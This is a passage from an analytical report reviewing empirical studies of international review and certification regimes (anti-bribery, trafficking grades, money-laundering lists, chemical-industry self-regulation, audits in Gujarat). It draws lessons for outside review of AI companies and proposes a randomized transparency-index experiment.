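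Before 2010, the bribery rate was about 30 per cent among companies from member countries and 21 per cent among other companies. Afterwards, the rate for companies from member countries fell by about eight percentage points, while the rate for other companies rose to nearly 27 per cent. After adjusting for the companies' industries and other characteristics, Jensen and Malesky estimated that bribery by companies from member countries had fallen by 19.3 percentage points relative to the others.

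Most of that gap came from an estimated 14.4-point rise in bribery by the other companies. Bribery by companies from member countries fell by only about 5 points. The full gap measures the effect of the review only if, without it, bribery by companies from member countries would have risen as much as it did among their competitors. Jensen and Malesky think it would have, because Vietnam's entry into the World Trade Organization had created more opportunities for corruption.

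Japanese and South Korean companies also showed a fall of 21 points relative to those from Taiwan and Singapore. This comparison reduces the problem of selection because all four economies are rich and trade heavily, and Taiwan is outside the convention largely because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations, not because it wanted to protect bribery.

The results also depended on whether a company's home country had investigated or punished bribery abroad. Companies from countries that had done so reduced their bribery by about 8 points, or 22.5 points relative to companies from outside the convention. Companies from the other member countries bribed about as often as before. Jensen and Malesky conclude that concern for reputation kept these companies from following their competitors, but only a real risk of punishment made companies bribe less. They found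 no reliable evidence of an effect on kickbacks for government contracts.

A company could also have appeared to improve by hiding its bribes in the fee of a local law or consulting firm that paid the official on its behalf. Hiring such a firm was one of the harmless steps on both lists, so a company that switched to this method would have counted as having stopped bribing.

### Bribery by competitors outside the convention

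The convention may have partly caused the rise in bribery by other companies. *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) tested this with 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery between 2000 and 2019. It excluded cases that first came to light in the bribing company's own country, because including them would make companies appear more corrupt if their government investigated them more closely. That left 658 cases.

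Once a country entered the third phase, bribery by its companies fell by the equivalent of 135 per cent relative to bribery by companies from other countries. The figure can exceed 100 because it combines a decrease in one group with an increase in the other. Bribery by companies under review fell substantially where the two groups rarely competed, with little sign that other companies had taken their place. Where competition was most intense, companies outside the review added nearly twice as many cases as those under review had cut.

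This finding casts doubt on the 19.3-point estimate from Vietnam. If the convention itself pushed competitors towards bribery, their behaviour does not show what would have happened without it, and the estimate overstates the benefit. Vietnam may also have ended up with more bribery overall, even though the companies under review bribed less.

The data include only bribes that someone discovered. Crippa and colleagues cite earlier work showing that companies from countries that enforced the convention became more likely to hide bribes behind Vietnamese subcontractors. Some of the apparent fall in bribery may therefore be due to better concealment.

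AI companies could face the same kind of leakage. If a review persuades one developer to delay a risky model, customers may switch to a competitor that nobody reviews. This was one of Anthropic's arguments for giving up its unilateral pause commitment. The bribery results suggest that the argument is reasonable where competition is close, but also that reviewing more competitors is a better answer than giving up the review.

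### American grades on human trafficking

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that grades other governments' efforts against human trafficking from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3.

Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, studied whether countries responded to the US State Department's annual reports on human trafficking by making all forms of trafficking a crime. Fewer than 10 per cent of states had done so when the reports began, and the share later reached about 70 per cent. The first report covered only 79 countries, so they could compare countries in the report with those not yet added. Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass such a law in any given year. If a country outside the report had a 5 per cent chance, a similar country in it would have a chance of roughly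 18 per cent. Countries on the report's watch list were also more likely to pass one.

Kelley and Simmons found no general pattern of American officials choosing countries that were about to change their laws anyway, although officials did put Jordan on the watch list partly to speed up a law that was already on its way. A country usually entered the report because it had a serious trafficking problem and enough information was available to grade it. American trade and aid did not predict inclusion. Countries with bad grades tended to be more corrupt and to have a weaker rule of law, which should have made reform harder.

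They had also received more American aid, had more groups working on trafficking and were more likely to have ratified a UN agreement on the subject. Kelley and Simmons adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for everything. For example, a country with a growing trafficking problem has its own reasons to pass a law, whether or not the State Department writes about it.

The study measured laws, not the number of people trafficked. A government can spend years passing a law and then fail to enforce it. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a safety framework after a poor grade has done something useful, but it has not yet changed how it releases models.

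The United States could also withhold some aid from countries with the worst grades, though it rarely did. The study therefore shows what happened when a powerful government publicly graded others every year, with a possible penalty for bad grades, but it does not isolate the effect of embarrassment.

### Money-laundering lists and the markets

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries that fall short of them. Iran and North Korea are the only listed countries with which it has called on other states to restrict transactions. Any financial penalty for the other listed countries has to come mostly from banks and investors.

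Julia Morse argued in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that blacklisting a country gives its government a reason to change its laws, because banks treat a listing as a warning about risk and may restrict lending. She found that listed countries were quicker to adopt laws against financing terrorism, especially if they were closely tied to international markets. She later made the argument in a book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*.

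The evidence that banks punish listed countries is much weaker. Morse's statistical model associated a listing with a fall of about 14 per cent in cross-border bank liabilities. But many countries lacked some of the economic figures the model used as controls, so only ten of the 47 listed countries remained in it. When those controls are removed and the missing countries are restored, the estimated fall is under 3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. There is no clear fall in foreign investment or World Bank aid either. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, also concluded that markets do not explain the lists' influence.

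Banks have good reasons to give the lists little attention. They have dozens of other lists to consult, and they can buy detailed information about individual clients, which is more useful than a judgement on a whole country.

Governments still behave as if a listing would be expensive. One official compared the prospect to having a gun to the head. In the *p × q × L* model of deterrence, L is the loss a government expects, which may be much larger than the loss it would actually suffer. But this influence is fragile, because a government that is listed without losing investment may worry less about the next listing.

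### Responsible Care and outside certification

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, after a leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Companies in the main trade association had to adopt codes on pollution, safety and dealing with local communities. For years the association did not require outside checks or expel companies for poor performance.

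In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies, using government data on more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. Members' emissions fell, but so did emissions across the whole industry, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

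Selection could partly explain this result, since heavily polluting companies had more reason to want a better image. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using factors such as regulatory pressure to predict which companies would join. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. However, regulatory pressure can also change a plant's pollution directly, which weakens the correction.

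By contrast, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a plant by 69 per cent. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops production, so the company has its own reasons to use good advice about preventing one. Most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. A programme that only spreads good practice may therefore prevent accidents but fail to reduce pollution, which fits the mixture of managerial and enforcement theories better than either theory alone.

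The Frontier Model Forum could show a similar pattern. Its members all benefit from learning how to prevent theft of their models, but they have much less reason to act on advice that would delay a profitable release.

In the mid-2000s the American association began requiring outside certification. The certifiers checked whether a company had a suitable management system, not whether its emissions were low. Because the rule applied to every member, researchers could not compare certified members with similar uncertified ones, so the effect of certification is hard to isolate.

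ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is a better comparison because companies choose whether to certify each plant. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certified ones complied better with pollution law. They tried to correct for well-run facilities being more likely to seek certification, but statistical correction is less reliable than random assignment.

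Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomized experiment on 473 polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Each plant had to hire an outside auditor, whom it chose and paid itself. Auditors commonly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements.

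Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. Plants were assigned to groups at random, so selection cannot explain these results. The experiment does not show which rule change mattered most. Honest audits also had consequences because the state regulator could punish polluters.

The six companies in the White House accord will choose their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat originally did. Nothing published about the accord provides for random assignment, a central fund or repeat checks.

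### Comparing the results

| Review | What researchers measured | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports on torture | How widespread torture was | Less torture with more review | Committed governments report more |
| Universal Periodic Review | Recommendations acted on | 48% at least partly | No comparison group; many easy recommendations |
| Anti-Bribery Convention, Vietnam | Bribes paid for a business licence | 19 points lower relative to other companies | Competitors may have bribed more because of the convention |
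| Anti-Bribery Convention, worldwide | Bribery cases exposed abroad | Large fall, partly or wholly offset by competitors | Better concealment |
| US trafficking grades | New criminal laws | 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely each year | Other pressure on the same countries |
| FATF lists | New laws; bank liabilities | Faster laws; no reliable effect on liabilities | Missing data on most listed countries |
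| Responsible Care, without certification | Toxic pollution; accidents | Pollution about 16% higher; accidents 69% less likely | Imperfect correction for who joined |
| ISO 14001 certification | Compliance with pollution law | Better compliance | Well-run plants seek certificates |
| Reformed audits in Gujarat | False reports; pollution | 80% fewer false reports; less pollution | A single Indian state with a regulator |

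The effects are hard to rank because the outcomes are different. A government can pass a trafficking law in a year or two, but it may need to retrain an entire police force to reduce torture. The clearest positive results are for public steps, such as passing a law, and for conduct that someone can measure or punish.

Repeated rounds of review seem to help in the torture studies, where the local groups that use the findings have time to organise. But repetition alone is not enough. Responsible Care continued for years while its members' pollution compared badly with non-members'. The Anti-Bribery Convention held two phases of review before 2010, and Crippa and colleagues found that entering the second phase did not have the effect that entering the third did.

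In the third phase, reviewers began asking about particular cases. That suggests specific findings matter, but member governments also brought many more bribery cases, 641 in 2010–2014 compared with 259 in the previous five years. Punishment is the more likely explanation for the reductions, because the study of Vietnam found none among companies from countries that did not enforce the law. The specific findings may still have contributed indirectly by embarrassing governments into enforcing it.

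Domestic pressure is part of the explanation for the findings on torture and trafficking, but neither set of studies separates its effect from other influences. News coverage of trafficking in a country rose after the State Department included the country in its trafficking report. But the report also contained recommendations for the government and raised the possibility of losing aid.

Material penalties matter most where breaking the promise is profitable and easy to hide. The money-laundering lists suggest that the threat of a penalty may be enough to get a law passed, even if the penalty is never imposed.

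### Which conditions exist for AI companies

AI companies already face repeated rounds of scoring and outside review. These also produce specific findings, which the summits do not.

Domestic pressure is less consistent. Journalists and campaigners noticed Google's late model card, and in a September 2026 poll most Americans worried that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm. But people rarely connect this worry to a particular broken promise. A large business customer that wrote the promise into its contract would be more like the local groups in the torture studies, because it would have the information and a reason to use it.

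Penalties are the weakest of the four. California's maximum fine for violating a safety framework is small compared with what a leading model can earn, and the White House accord has no penalties. Investors could in theory punish a company for a bad review, but the money-laundering evidence is a reason not to assume they will. Investors may have better information than a public grade, or care about other things.

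With so few frontier developers, it is hard to measure any of this as precisely as Jensen and Malesky could with thousands of companies. Randomizing indicators within each company could solve part of the problem. For each company, the Foundation Model Transparency Index could pick 50 of its 100 indicators at random, ask the company about those before scoring it, and score the other 50 without asking. If companies then disclosed more on the first 50, the questions would be the likely reason, since the same companies would be in both groups.

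Asking about one indicator might also prompt a company to disclose something related to another, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. The experiment would measure only disclosure, and some companies would refuse to answer. But it would cost very little and provide better evidence of added effect than any AI scorecard has so far.
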